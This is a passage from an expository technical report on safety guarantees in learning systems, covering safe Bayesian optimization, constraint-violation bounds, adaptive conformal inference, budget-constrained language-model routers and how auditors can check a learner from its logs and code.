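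The factor β has to be large enough for the bands to contain f in all rounds at once with probability at least 1 − δ. Fiedler and colleagues take their formula from a doctoral thesis by Abbasi-Yadkori:

β_t = B + (σ/√λ)·√( log det(I + K_t/λ) + 2·log(1/δ) ).

Here σ is the scale of the noise, λ is the noise variance that the model assumes, K_t is the matrix of kernel values between the settings tried so far, and B is an upper bound on the norm of f. For a linear function, the formula reduces to the confidence radius of linear bandits, with B in place of S, the known limit on the length of μ. The operator can compute the second term from the log and an estimate of the noise, but not B, which depends on the unknown function.

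Roughly, the norm measures how much a function varies compared with what the kernel treats as typical. We can build functions by adding bumps: f(x) = Σ a_i·k(x, x_i) has a bump of height a_i centred at each x_i. The squared norm of such a function, as Zhang, Park and Simeone (2023), in *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction*, write it, is

Σ_i Σ_j a_i·a_j·k(x_i, x_j).

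One bump of height 1 has norm 1, and two such bumps far apart have norm √2. Steep changes increase the norm much more, because they need tall bumps of opposite sign that nearly cancel. With the squared exponential kernel, a function that falls from 1 to −1 has a norm of at least 2.25 if it does so over one length scale, and at least 20 if it does so over a tenth of one. The norm of a given curve therefore depends on the length scale the designer picks.

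### Tests with a guessed β

Designers have rarely used the formula. Fiedler and colleagues found that every implementation they knew of replaced β with a heuristic, usually a constant such as 2 or 3. According to Stenger and colleagues, most practical applications in 2026 still do. The safety proof needs the band to hold at every setting in every round, and for a function with norm 10, the proved β is always above 10. A β of 2 gives a band that holds about 95 per cent of the time, because a Gaussian variable lies within two standard deviations of its mean that often, but this applies only to one setting at one moment and assumes that the model is right about f.

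Fiedler and colleagues first tested how often a band with β = 2 fails to contain the whole function. They generated 100 random functions with norm 10 and drew 10,000 sets of noisy readings from each. On average, the function left the band at one or more points in 2,727 of the 10,000 sets, with a standard deviation of 3,882 across functions. This spread suggests that the band nearly always failed for some functions and almost never for others.

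They then ran SafeOpt itself 10,000 times on each of 100 functions with norm 10, with 20 trials per run. They set δ = 0.01 in the proved β. In the table, final performance is how far the learner's preferred setting lies above the threshold, as a share of the largest possible distance.

| Choice of β | Runs that never started exploring | Unsafe runs, average | Unsafe runs, worst function | Final performance |
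|---|---|---|---|---|
| constant, β = 2 | 1.9% | 3.95% | 28.62% | 88.8% |
| formula with B = 2.5 | 3.2% | 0.86% | 13.38% | 88.8% |
| formula with B = 10, the true norm | 30.4% | 0 | 0 | 82.5% |
| formula with B = 20 | 68.3% | 0 | 0 | 76.7% |

On the worst function, 2,862 of the 10,000 runs had a breach with β = 2. No run on any function had a breach with the β from the proof and the true norm.

The row for B = 2.5 should worry an auditor more than the row for β = 2. On average, 0.86 per cent of its runs were unsafe, which is below the 1 per cent that δ allows, so an auditor who saw only the average would have passed a learner whose B was a quarter of the true norm. The theorem's limit of 1 per cent applies to each function separately, and on the worst function 1,338 of 10,000 runs were unsafe. An operator has one machine and doesn't know in advance whether it resembles the worst function.

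These conditions were also fairly easy, since the functions were one-dimensional and came from the kernel's own space, and the learner knew the right length scale. Stenger and colleagues mention an application by Wischnewski and others where wrong kernel settings led to actual safety violations.

### Why engineering knowledge does not give the norm

An engineer may know how fast a temperature can rise or how large a sensor's error can be. Fiedler and colleagues reviewed the known mathematical descriptions of the norm and found none that would let the engineer derive a value for B from such knowledge.

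The norm can be thought of as an energy that gives fast ripples more weight than slow ones. With the squared exponential kernel, a ripple whose wavelength is one length scale has a norm more than 10,000 times that of a slow variation of the same height. Few engineers would notice such a ripple if it were a thousandth as high as the slow variation, but adding it would make the norm more than ten times larger. A curve with a single kink, such as the response of a valve that reaches its stop, has no finite norm under this kernel.

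A function's behavior at unsafe settings adds to its norm, even though the learner must never try those settings. Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, give the example of a system that multiplies its deviation from the target by a constant a at every step. At a = 0.9999 it slowly returns to the target, and at a = 1.0001 it drifts away exponentially. Performance can collapse over this tiny change in a, which increases the norm of the whole function.

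Safety needs an upper bound on the norm of f. Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler (2026) explain in *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* that a finite set of exact readings generally gives only a lower bound, because f may have a narrow spike between two readings.

Choosing a very large B as a precaution may prevent exploration from ever beginning. Suppose the learner knows one safe setting, with a performance 0.5 above a threshold of zero, the noise has standard deviation 0.1, and δ is 0.01. SafeOpt can't add a neighbouring setting until the lower bound at the known one exceeds the threshold. If the errors in the readings cancel out, this takes at least 8 readings of the same setting with B = 10, 24 with B = 20 and 437 with B = 100. A run of 20 trials with B = 20 would end before the learner had tried anything new. Without some idea of the true norm, a designer can't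 tell whether 20 is cautious enough or 100 is needed.

Newer methods still assume a known bound. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (Tokmak, Schön and Baumann, 2025) extends the guarantee to heavy-tailed noise but assumes that the designer knows the norm. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes a similar assumption about the error in its prior model of how the system moves.

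### A slope limit in place of the norm

Fiedler and colleagues propose dropping the norm from the safety test. Their method, Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimization or LoSBO, keeps SafeOpt's search but computes the safe set without the Gaussian process. Suppose that no noise value ever exceeds E in size. After a reading y at setting x, the learner adds every setting x′ for which

y − E − G·|x − x′| ≥ h.

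The true performance at x is at least y − E, and it falls by at most G·|x − x′| between x and x′. If a reading is 0.5 above the threshold, with E = 0.1 and G = 2, then every setting within 0.2 of x is safe. This guarantee holds with certainty, not just with high probability. The factor β now affects only the search, so the operator can change it during a run without risking a breach.

On the same 100 functions, LoSBO had no unsafe runs and failed to start in only 0.02 per cent of runs. Its final performance was 90.9 per cent, better than that of any version of SafeOpt in the table. But the researchers had calculated G from the true function and added 10 per cent, so the premise was guaranteed to hold. The experiment doesn't show what happens when G is too low.

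LoSBO replaces the norm with two numbers, the slope limit G and the noise limit. The operator needs both before the first trial, because estimating G from trials would require trials that are already safe. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, suggest deriving G from physical knowledge or detailed simulations. Tokmak and colleagues object that estimating a slope limit is about as hard as estimating the norm. Their objection is reasonable near the edge of stability, where the slope can also be very large. Still, a slope limit has physical units, so a control engineer can argue about whether it is plausible, which is hardly possible with a norm of 10.

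The noise limit excludes Gaussian noise, which has no maximum. It also makes each certificate depend on a single reading, so LoSBO, unlike SafeOpt, can't average out the noise by repeating a trial. If E equals the true noise limit, a safe setting can still produce a reading below h and look like a breach. Fiedler and colleagues set E to twice the true limit in their experiments to prevent such false alarms.

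LoSBO has no proof that it finds a good setting. Its inventors suspect that it fails to explore properly in some unusual cases, though they saw no such failures in their experiments. Menn and others have since applied it to a car's steering controller.

### Estimating the norm from data

Tokmak and colleagues keep the norm in the safety test but have the learner estimate it. Before each trial, the learner generates 1,000 random functions from the kernel's space that fit the readings so far, up to noise. It computes their norms, discards some of the largest and sets B to the largest that remains. A neural network can raise B further, but the proof doesn't rely on the network.

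The designer chooses two risk levels, which determine how many norms the learner may discard. With the paper's settings, it may discard nearly 80 of the 1,000. The theorem then gives 99 per cent confidence that B is high enough with probability at least 90 per cent. Combined with δ = 0.01, this makes a whole run safe with probability at least 0.9 × 0.99, or about 89 per cent. An operator who wants 99 per cent would need stricter settings, which raise B and slow exploration.

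In a test on 200 functions with known norms, the estimate was too low for two. The researchers also tuned two settings of the controller for a real Furuta pendulum, a rod that a rotating arm has to balance upright. All 30 trials were safe. That shows the method can work on hardware, but 30 safe trials on one machine are weak evidence for a probability of 89 per cent.

The substituted premise is that the norm of f and the norms of the random functions are independent draws from the same distribution. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that f is fixed and nobody can sample from the distribution it came from, so the assumption amounts to a prior belief about f. The designer also chooses how many bumps the random functions have and how tall they may be, and both choices affect the norms. The method therefore replaces a guess about B with a guess about how to generate random functions. *PACSBO*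 (Tokmak, Schön and Baumann, 2024), an earlier version, assumed instead that the average norm of the random functions is at least the norm of f, which is no easier to check.

Wenzel and colleagues estimate the norm without using random functions. Their method takes exact readings on finer and finer grids, tracks how the lower bound on the norm rises and extrapolates to its limit. In 15 of 16 cases with a known norm, the upper estimate was at least as large as the true value, and in the other it fell short by less than 0.01 per cent. The premise is that f is smooth enough, and the grid dense enough, for the trend to be reliable. The grid covers all settings, including unsafe ones, so the method can't help a learner that may only try safe settings on a real machine. It suits functions that a computer can evaluate without danger, such as an existing control program that engineers want to replace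 with a faster approximation.

### Limiting the share of unsafe trials

Zhang and colleagues assume nothing about f, and in return they allow some breaches. The operator of their method, SAFE-BOCP, chooses a tolerated share α of unsafe trials. The method uses online conformal prediction, a technique that widens or narrows a model's error margins according to how often they have failed. The learner keeps a balance Δ and updates it after each trial:

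Δ_{t+1} = Δ_t + η·(b_t − α′).

Here b_t is 1 if the trial was unsafe and 0 otherwise, η is a step size, and α′ is a target below α. The factor β rises with Δ and becomes infinite when Δ reaches 1. The safe set then shrinks to the settings the designer knew to be safe at the start, so no breach can occur until Δ falls below 1 again. Therefore Δ cannot exceed 1 + η. Adding up the updates over T trials shows that the number of breaches is at most α′T plus a constant, and the designer sets α′ so that this bound equals αT.

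This violation balance counts breaches, and its guarantee holds for every function and every kernel. In one simulation, Zhang and colleagues set the kernel's length scale three times too long. More than 10 per cent of SafeOpt's trials were unsafe, even when its norm bound B matched the function's norm under the correct kernel. Their method stayed below its 10 per cent target.

The learner still needs to start with known safe settings it can return to, and its feedback must reveal every breach. If the feedback is noisy, the operator must also know a bound on how often large errors occur. The learner then counts every reading below a stricter threshold as a breach, and the limit on unsafe trials holds with probability at least 1 − δ.

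The proof also needs αT to be greater than 1, so in a run of 20 trials α has to be above 5 per cent. The balance ignores severity, so a trial that destroys the machine counts the same as one that narrowly misses the threshold. Zhang and colleagues demonstrate the method on film recommendations, where a trial is unsafe if the user rates the film below 4 out of 5. A few unsafe trials in a hundred are tolerable there, but even one would be unacceptable if it overheated a reactor.

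## What a proved bound says about one deployment

Even when every premise of a theorem holds, an auditor still has to work out what the bound permits in one run of known length. For example, Balasundaram and colleagues proved that hard violation under the projection rule with two-dimensional actions is at most 4GD·T^(1/3). With G = D = 1 and T = 10,000, total violation is at most about 86, or 0.0086 per round on average.

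### How many bad rounds a bound permits

No single violation can exceed 1 here, because some action satisfies every constraint and the learner is never further than D from it. The bound alone therefore permits 86 consecutive rounds of the worst possible violation. It also permits up to 861 rounds with a violation of at least 0.1 each, since N such rounds add at least 0.1·N to the total.

The proof gives a much stronger guarantee than the theorem states. It limits the sum of p_t^(3/2) to 6.66, where p_t is the distance from the learner's action to the set of actions still permitted after round t. A violation of size v requires a distance of at least v, so at most 6.66/v^(3/2) rounds can have one. At most six rounds can therefore have the worst violation, however long the run lasts.

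The table gives the largest number of rounds, out of 10,000, that can have a violation of a given size. The last column uses Sinha and Vaze's rule for penalizing violations, whose bound of 4GD√T·ln(2(1 + 2T)) comes to 4,239.

| Violation of at least | Projection, from the theorem | Projection, from the proof | Pricing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86 | 6 | 4,238 |
| 0.5 | 172 | 18 | 8,477 |
| 0.1 | 861 | 210 | 10,000 |
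| 0.01 | 8,617 | 6,664 | 10,000 |

The pricing bound holds in any number of dimensions, but it permits a violation of 0.1 in every round. The average it permits falls to 0.0086 only after about 83 million rounds. If a paper states only that violation is of order √T log T, an auditor can't fill in the table, because the constant is missing. Over 10,000 rounds, √T·ln T is 921, so a constant above 11 puts the bound over 10,000, which is the most violation any learner could accumulate.

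### Restarts, copies and failure probabilities

Suppose the operator splits the deployment into ten runs of 1,000 rounds and the learner starts from scratch each time, perhaps after a software update. Each run has a bound of 40, so the total bound rises from 86 to 400. In general, splitting a deployment into k equal runs multiplies the total bound by k^(2/3). A restart does not raise the bound if the learner reloads its stored constraints, because the proof then covers the whole deployment as one run. The auditor should ask what a restart deletes, and whether that includes the stored constraints.

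A thousand copies that each run for 10,000 rounds have a combined bound of about 86,000. How much it helps to pool the constraints they discover depends partly on when they act. If the copies take turns and some action satisfies all their constraints, they are equivalent to one learner running for ten million rounds, and the bound is 862. If they all act at the same moment, all thousand can violate the same new constraint before any of them can share it, and the worst case stays at 86,000.

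Failure probabilities add up too. If each copy has a 1 per cent chance of failure per run, a thousand copies run once each will have ten failures on average. If the failures are independent, the chance of having none is about 0.004 per cent. But if all the copies learn from the same noisy sensor, they may fail together, with a 1 per cent chance of a thousand failures. The average is ten in both cases, so an auditor needs to know which data the copies share.

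To keep the chance of any failure among the thousand runs at 0.01, the designer can set δ to 0.00001 for each run. For the linear bandits described earlier, this widens the confidence radius by no more than 58 per cent.

### When the violations fall

The violation bounds for adversarial constraints hold even if the opponent knows the learning rule. Sinha and Vaze prove theirs against an opponent that adapts to the learner. Their rule is deterministic, so anyone who knows it and has seen the past rounds can predict the next action. An operator can therefore publish such a rule for an audit without weakening the guarantee. Randomised learners need more care, because their bounds are usually proved only for an opponent that hasn't seen the current round's random draw.

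The opponent still controls when the violation happens. Suppose the speed limit in the running example stays at 1 for 9,000 rounds while the learner runs at full speed, and then drops to 0. The learner exceeds the new limit by 1, which uses up all the hard violation that the projection rule's one-dimensional bound allows. If the machine is a vehicle, the opponent can lower the limit just as someone is crossing the road. A violation of the same size does more harm then than when the road is empty, and the 9,000 earlier rounds without a violation gave no warning of it.

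In the plane, the proof also limits the total violation in any 100 rounds to about 19, but those rounds can fall anywhere in the run. Without such a geometric argument, limiting clusters of violations takes a separate theorem. Bechavod and colleagues prove one for signed sums, in which underspending offsets overspending. They show that the total over every interval of consecutive rounds grows more slowly than the interval's length, which rules out long stretches of constant overspending. An earlier method's bounds grew in proportion to the number of intervals, while theirs grow with its logarithm. A run of 10,000 rounds contains about 50 million intervals, and the logarithm of that number is about 18.

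Regret ignores how the opponent would have reacted to the comparator, so it can hide a large loss. Suppose the limit is 0.5 until the learner first exceeds 0.4, and 0.1 from then on. The projection rule plays 0, then 0.5, then 0.1 for the rest of the run. Its hard violation is 0.4, and its regret against 0.1, the best action that satisfies every constraint, is −0.3. Both figures look good, but a learner that had kept to 0.4 would never have triggered the lower limit and would have done better by about 3,000 over 10,000 rounds.

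### Adaptive conformal inference

Online conformal prediction, which limited the share of unsafe trials in SAFE-BOCP, can also give a long-run guarantee for predictions without assumptions about the data. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) presents a well-known version. The learner predicts a range for the next outcome, such as the volatility of a share price tomorrow, and the range should miss the outcome in a fraction α of rounds, such as 10 per cent. Each round has three steps.

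1. Look at the errors of recent predictions, and make the range just wide enough to have covered a share 1 − α_t of them.
2. Observe the outcome. Set err_t to 1 if the range missed it and to 0 otherwise.
3. Set α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − err_t), where γ is a small step size.

A miss lowers α_t, which widens the next range. The range becomes unlimited if α_t falls below 0 and empty if it rises above 1.

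The guarantee follows from these two extremes. An unlimited range can't miss, so α_t rises again after falling below 0. An empty range always misses, so α_t falls again after rising above 1. Each update changes α_t by less than γ, which keeps it between −γ and 1 + γ. Adding up the updates over T rounds gives

γ·(number of misses − αT) = α_1 − α_{T+1}.

The right side is between α_1 − 1 − γ and α_1 + γ, so the share of misses differs from α by at most (max{α_1, 1 − α_1} + γ)/(γT), the bound Gibbs and Candès state. With their step size of 0.005, α = α_1 = 0.1 and T = 10,000, the share is between 8.2 and 11.8 per cent. An auditor who worries only about too many misses can use the upper limit, α_1 + γ, alone. This gives a much tighter bound of 1,021 misses, 21 above the target of 1,000.

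Misses can still cluster, because a long run without misses allows more of them later. If outcomes are perfectly predictable for 1,800 rounds, α_t climbs from 0.1 to 1. An opponent can then cause about 220 misses in a row before the range becomes unlimited.

Gibbs and Candès tested the method on the volatility of twelve stocks, with a target of 90 per cent coverage. Coverage over two-year windows stayed close to the target for all twelve. A version with a fixed α_t failed badly for some, including Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis.

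### Exact coverage from useless predictions

A learner that makes no use of the data can meet the same guarantee. If it gives an unlimited range in nine rounds out of ten and an empty one in the tenth, it misses exactly 10 per cent of outcomes. Liang, Ren and Chen (2026), in *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction*, use such a learner to argue for a different measure. They add up, over all rounds, the absolute gap between the chance of covering the outcome and the target chance. For this learner, the total is at least αT.

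A badly tuned version of the real method behaves much the same way. In a common variant, the learner adjusts the width directly, raising it by 0.9η after a miss and lowering it by 0.1η after a hit. If no prediction error exceeds B, the number of misses differs from αT by at most (B + η)/η, so a larger η gives a better bound. Suppose η is 10B and the width starts at 0. The first miss raises the width to 9B, and the learner covers the next nine outcomes while the width shrinks by B per round. The width is then back to 0, so the learner misses again, and the cycle repeats whatever the data are unless a prediction is exactly right. Liu, Dobriban and Orabona (2026), in *Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms*, describe the same cycle and call coverage alone "a meaningless metric".

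The researchers compared four methods on American Express share prices from 2008 to 2018, with a target of 95 per cent. UP-OCP is their own method, and KT is an earlier one with no settings to tune. DtACI, from *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022), combines several copies of adaptive conformal inference with different step sizes. SF-OGD is a form of gradient descent, which they tuned with hindsight.

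| Method | Coverage | Longest run of misses | Median width | 90th percentile of width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UP-OCP | 93.2% | 4 days | 11.5 | 32.3 |
| KT | 92.0% | 15 days | 12.9 | 32.5 |
| DtACI | 95.6% | 6 days | 12.6 | unlimited |
| SF-OGD | 94.8% | 3 days | 13.8 | 32.3 |

Only DtACI reached the target, but it gave an unlimited range on at least a tenth of the days. On the other days it missed roughly 5 to 6 per cent of outcomes, so its finite ranges were reasonable. An auditor who saw only the coverage column would have ranked it first. *Online Conformal Prediction with Efficiency Guarantees* (2025) observes that researchers usually prove coverage but only measure the size of the ranges, and it looks for guarantees on both.

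Low regret doesn't guarantee correct coverage either. *The Relationship between No-Regret Learning and Online Conformal Prediction* (Ramalingam, Kiyani and Roth, 2025) shows that standard regret bounds imply correct coverage when the data are drawn independently from one distribution, but not when an opponent chooses the data. Liu and colleagues give an example in which the prediction error is always S and the learner sets the width to S + 1/√t. For α = 0.1, the learner's regret over 10,000 rounds is at most 20, but it never misses, so its coverage is 100 per cent instead of 90.

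Enforcing the long-run miss rate too tightly also makes individual rounds less reliable. An ideal predictor that misses with probability 0.1 in each of 10,000 independent rounds has 1,000 misses on average, with a standard deviation of 30. In about 24 per cent of runs it has more than 1,021 misses, which adaptive conformal inference never does. To stay within that limit, the method has to widen its ranges even after misses that were due to chance.

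In *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, Gui, Barber and Ma (2026) measure how far such a guarantee moves a learner from the ideal predictor. They count the rounds in which exactly one of the two misses. Suppose the learner must keep its share of misses over T rounds within about T^(−β) of α on every data sequence. For independent draws, the smallest count it can guarantee is of order √T if β is at most 1/2, and T^β if β is larger. A tolerance of about √T misses, or 100 in 10,000 rounds if we ignore constants, therefore doesn't change the order of the count, because learning the distribution already leads to about √T such rounds. A tolerance that stays fixed as T grows, such as 21 misses, makes the count proportional to T.

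All these methods also assume that the learner observes the outcome whether or not it predicted well. In *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (2026), the learner observes the outcome only in rounds where it declines to predict. The paper's method therefore has to limit both the share of declined rounds and the share of misses.

### Neural networks and the loss of convexity

Adaptive conformal inference works with any predictor, including a neural network retrained every day. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) presents a method that revises past prediction errors whenever the model changes. The original guarantee still holds because its proof uses only the update of α_t and the record of hits and misses.

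The methods for convex constraints don't have this freedom when the learner's action is the network's full set of weights. Suppose the constraint value is negative only at speeds below 0.5, but has a local minimum of 0.2 at speed 0.8. A learner that penalizes violations and slides into this minimum stays there, because raising the penalty makes the sides steeper and pulls the learner back towards 0.8. At 0.2 per round, the violations add up to 200,000 over a million rounds, more than three times what Sinha and Vaze's theorem allows for a convex constraint.

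Projection fails for related reasons. If the permitted set is not convex, moving to its nearest point can take the learner further from the comparator, and the regret proof requires that this never happens. The half-spaces used to save storage can fail too, because the tangent may lie above the constraint function and exclude actions that the constraint permits.

Designers can keep a theorem's guarantee if the network only makes a prediction or proposal and a simple rule on top of it sets a threshold or mixes a few fixed options. If the rule mixes options, the expected loss and expected constraint value are linear in the probabilities of choosing each option, whatever the options contain, but the guarantee covers only the expected violation.

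Bechavod and colleagues remove the need for convex actions in another way. Their learner predicts the outcome of the round, and the decision maker picks what would be the best permitted action if the prediction were correct. The actions can be anything, even computer programs, but rewards and constraint values must be linear in the outcome. A meter with a switch, as in bandits with knapsacks, works without this linearity.

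### Language-model routers with a budget

Routing between language models suits this design because requests arrive one at a time and the router picks a model for each, weighing quality against price. Although the models are neural networks, the router only chooses from a list of them.

Most of this work limits the average cost. *Near-Optimal Online Deployment and Routing for Streaming LLMs* (2025) requires the expected cost per request to be at most b plus a term that approaches zero as the number of requests, T, grows. It uses this limit instead of a hard budget because it is more flexible. The extra term may matter to whoever pays. Suppose each request costs at most one unit, b is 0.05 and the total overspend is of order √T. After 10,000 requests, the budget is 500 units and the overspend, ignoring constants, is 100 units, or 20 per cent of the budget.

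Other routers keep a violation balance. *ProgRouter* (2026) assigns models to the steps of a multi-agent task, and a growing balance makes it less likely to choose expensive models. *Online Learning for Multi-Layer Hierarchical Inference under Partial and Policy-Dependent Feedback* (2026) shows that its resource limits hold on average as T goes to infinity if the expected balance grows more slowly than T. That condition alone does not give a numerical bound on violations for a run of any particular length.

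*Chance-Constrained Personalized LLM Routing with Online Preference Learning* (2026) measured what the balance contributes. Its router minimises cost while keeping the chance of an unsatisfied user below a tolerance. When the researchers removed either the balance or a safety margin for estimation errors, costs fell but the router almost never met the constraint. The test with real language models used a formula to simulate user satisfaction. *PROTEUS* (2026) also treats quality as the constraint. Its router is trained by reinforcement learning to meet a quality target that the operator sets while the system is running.

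An average-cost limit gives little protection to someone with a fixed monthly budget, because one very long response can use up what is left. *Pathwise-Budgeted LLM Routing* (Qin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studies a budget that ends service as soon as actual spending reaches it. Before each call, the router estimates each model's chance of solving the task and subtracts a cautious estimate of the call's cost, multiplied by a weight that rises when spending runs ahead of plan. The cost estimate comes from the upper tail of the model's response lengths. After a failed attempt, the router decides whether a retry is worth the money.

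The call that crosses the budget still finishes, so the overshoot is at most one call, much as in bandits with knapsacks. If the response is capped at 128,000 tokens and the assumed price is $10 per million tokens, that call's output costs at most $1.28.

At the tightest budgets tested, the router solved an average of 216 mathematics problems from MATH500 and 85 science questions from GPQA. Both figures are more than twice those of the best online competitor the researchers implemented. On coding problems, the router solved 682 for $0.81, while a commercial router in its default mode solved 623 for $22.86. The $0.81 covers only the test phase, while the $22.86 covers a complete run, so the true saving is probably smaller than the 31-fold difference in cost per solved problem.

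All these routers constrain cost, capacity or quality, and none sets a limit on harmful answers. Cost is the easiest to constrain because the provider's bill shows it exactly after every call. A limit on harmful answers would need a judge for each answer, and the judge would make mistakes. The learner would then face the restrictions that Aggarwal proved for learning with noisy measurements.

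## Checking a changing learner from its logs and code

A provider's bill shows what each call by a language-model router cost, but not whether the router follows the learning rule whose bound the operator quotes. To rely on that bound, an auditor has to answer three questions, each requiring a different kind of access to the system.

| Question | Access needed | What the auditor can compute |
|---|---|---|
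| Does the system run the stated rule? | code, settings, logged inputs and random draws | every update, for comparison with the logged action |
| Do the theorem's premises hold? | logged values and slopes, and experiments with the meter | counterexamples, but rarely a proof |
| How much violation has occurred? | constraint values from a meter the auditor trusts | terminal, budget and hard violation |

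Whether the system follows its rule, whether the premises of the guarantee hold, and whether a violation has occurred are separate questions. A system can follow its rule exactly while a premise fails, and faulty code may not have caused a violation yet because the limits happened to be loose.

### Replaying the updates

If the learning rule is deterministic, the auditor can recompute each action from the log. For Sinha and Vaze's pricing rule, the log must contain the action, the gradient of the loss, and the value and gradient of the constraint. With ten-dimensional actions, this is 31 numbers per round, or about 250 megabytes for a million rounds. The auditor starts each update from the logged action, so rounding errors can't build up, and compares the result with the next logged action.

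Two computers may round differently, so the comparison needs a tolerance, and it has to be very small. Suppose each action may be up to a distance e from the one online gradient descent prescribes. In the regret proof, the squared distance to the comparator can then grow by about an extra 2De each round, which adds about eG·T^(3/2) to the regret bound. With G = D = 1 and a million rounds, a tolerance of 10^(−6) adds 1,000, which doubles the bound, while a tolerance of 10^(−12) adds 0.001.

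To check a randomised rule, an auditor also needs the random draws. Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024) note in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* that a seller can use cryptography to convince a regulator that it drew its prices from the probabilities in its log. The operator can, for example, publish a cryptographic fingerprint of its random seed before the run and reveal the seed afterwards. If the auditor adds a number of its own once the fingerprint is public, the operator can't search for a convenient seed.

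Replay shows that the system followed the rule on the logged inputs, but those inputs may be false. An operator could log a speed limit of 0.6 when the real one was 0.5, or delete the rounds that went badly. Where possible, the auditor should get the inputs from someone other than the operator, such as the provider that issues the bill. If each record contains a fingerprint of the one before, deleting a record later leaves a fingerprint that doesn't match.

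Safe sets are easier to check. Their guarantee holds no matter how the learner chooses within the set, so the auditor only has to recompute the set and confirm that each action was in it. The operator doesn't have to disclose the neural network that proposed the actions.

Hartline and colleagues argue that inspecting a pricing algorithm's code requires expensive experts, may leak trade secrets and reveals little when the algorithm is a neural network. They also object to tests on simulated inputs, because these cover a tiny share of the inputs the algorithm will receive in use and because a system can recognise that it is being tested, as Volkswagen's cars did in emissions tests. The objection to inspecting code is weaker for learning rules that consist of a few lines of arithmetic, but it still applies to the software around them.

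### Looking for counterexamples to the premises

When the constraint is the same function in every round, a log can show that it is not convex. For example, the constraint that is negative only at speeds below 0.5 and has a local minimum of 0.2 at speed 0.8 has a flat tangent at 0.8. If it were convex, it would be at least 0.2 everywhere, so one logged value below 0.2 shows that it isn't. If no logged value lies below the tangent at another logged action, some convex function fits the whole log, but the true function may still be non-convex between the logged actions.

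If the constraint changes every round, the learner observes each function at only one action. A single value and slope always fit a straight line, so this log can never disprove convexity. But Sinha and Vaze's rule uses nothing except these values and slopes. It would have taken the same actions, with the same violations, if every function had been equal to its tangent at the learner's action. Its violation bound therefore holds, with or without convexity, if all slopes are at most G and some action x satisfies

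g_t(x_t) + ∇g_t(x_t)·(x − x_t) ≤ 0

for every round t with a breach. Searching for such an action is a routine computation when K has flat sides. A learner stuck at speed 0.8 fails the check immediately, because the inequality there is 0.2 ≤ 0. The auditor doesn't need this check to measure past violation, which it can simply add up. Its use is to show from which round the theorem no longer gives a reason to expect the total to stay low.

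The largest slope in the log shows only that G is at least that large. If 10,000 independent rounds contain no slope above the stated G, the auditor can be 95 per cent confident that such slopes occur in at most 0.03 per cent of rounds, or about three in every 10,000. If an opponent picks the functions, the log doesn't support even this conclusion.

The auditor needs an experiment to check assumptions about noise, because the log mixes meter errors with real changes. The auditor can apply a known load to the meter many times and record the errors. This gives a good estimate of their standard deviation σ but little information about rare, large errors. An error that occurs once in a million readings has a 99 per cent chance of not appearing in 10,000 readings. Some assumptions are even harder to check, such as the bound on the unknown function's norm in safe Bayesian optimization.

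### An auditor with the same meter

With exact constraint values, the auditor can compute all the violation measures in one pass, using the reserve recursion for budget violation. The auditor should use the raw values rather than the learner's own balance. Yu and colleagues' rule and LEDGER both subtract extra terms from their balances, which can therefore understate the violation.

If the values come only from the learner's noisy meter, the auditor can't measure hard violation either. In Aggarwal's two indistinguishable situations, a learner that runs at 1/2 for 1,000 rounds has a hard violation of zero if the limit is fixed and about 125 if it moves. Any estimate computed from the readings has the same probability distribution in both situations, so its expected errors in the two must add up to at least 125. An auditor that always reports 62.5 is off by about 62.5 either way, and a log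 ten times as long makes the error ten times as large.

Budget violation is easier to check because meter errors partly cancel over an interval. The expected error in the auditor's figure is at most 4σ√T. With σ = 0.25, this bound is about 32 over 1,000 rounds and 1,000 over a million.

To measure hard violation, the auditor needs more accurate data, but not for every round. Suppose it picks 100 of the 1,000 rounds at random after the learner has acted and inspects them with an accurate instrument. If the limit moves, the average overspend in these rounds will be about 0.125, with a standard error of 0.012, so the auditor will estimate a total of about 125, give or take 12. If the limit is fixed, every inspected overspend will be zero.

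### Tests that allow constant checking

An auditor who monitors a learner all year will want to test it again whenever new data arrive. Ordinary statistical tests aren't valid when repeated this way, because each repetition adds another chance of a false alarm. *Who Drifted* (2026) examined a common practice in monitoring language models, repeating a test at the 5 per cent level after every observation. On two datasets where nothing had changed, this practice raised false alarms in 75 and 67 per cent of runs.

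A betting test avoids this problem. Suppose an operator states that each round has at most a 10 per cent chance of a breach, whatever happened before. The auditor starts with an imaginary wealth of 1 and bets against the statement in every round. A breach multiplies the wealth by 2.8, and a round without one multiplies it by 0.8. If the statement is true, the average factor is at most 0.1 × 2.8 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1, so the auditor can't expect to gain. The chance that the wealth ever reaches 20 is therefore at most 5 per cent, by the argument used for the safe sets of linear bandits. The auditor can check the wealth after every round and raise the alarm if it reaches 20.

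| Round | Breaches so far | Wealth |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 1 | 1.79 |
| 5 | 2 | 4.01 |
| 8 | 3 | 7.19 |
| 10 | 4 | 16.1 |
| 12 | 5 | 36.1 |

In this run, the alarm comes in round 12. If the true breach rate is 30 per cent, the alarm takes about 20 rounds on average. At 15 per cent, these bets tend to lose money even though the operator's statement is still false. A smaller bet, with factors of 1.5 and 0.944, would reach 20 in about 250 rounds at that rate.

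The auditor doesn't know the right bet size in advance. In *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023) set it with an online learning rule, so the auditor's test is also a learner with low regret. Their auditor checks whether a model gives two groups the same average score. In each round it chooses a bet size λ, then receives one score between 0 and 1 from each group and multiplies its wealth by 1 + λ·(difference). If the true gap is Δ, the expected number of rounds before an alarm is at most of order log(1/(Δ²α))/Δ², where α is the permitted chance of a false alarm. For a gap of 0.03, which they found in credit data, and α = 0.05, this is about 11,000 rounds if we ignore constants. If the auditor tolerates a gap of up to 0.02, Δ becomes the excess, 0.01, and the figure rises to about 120,000.

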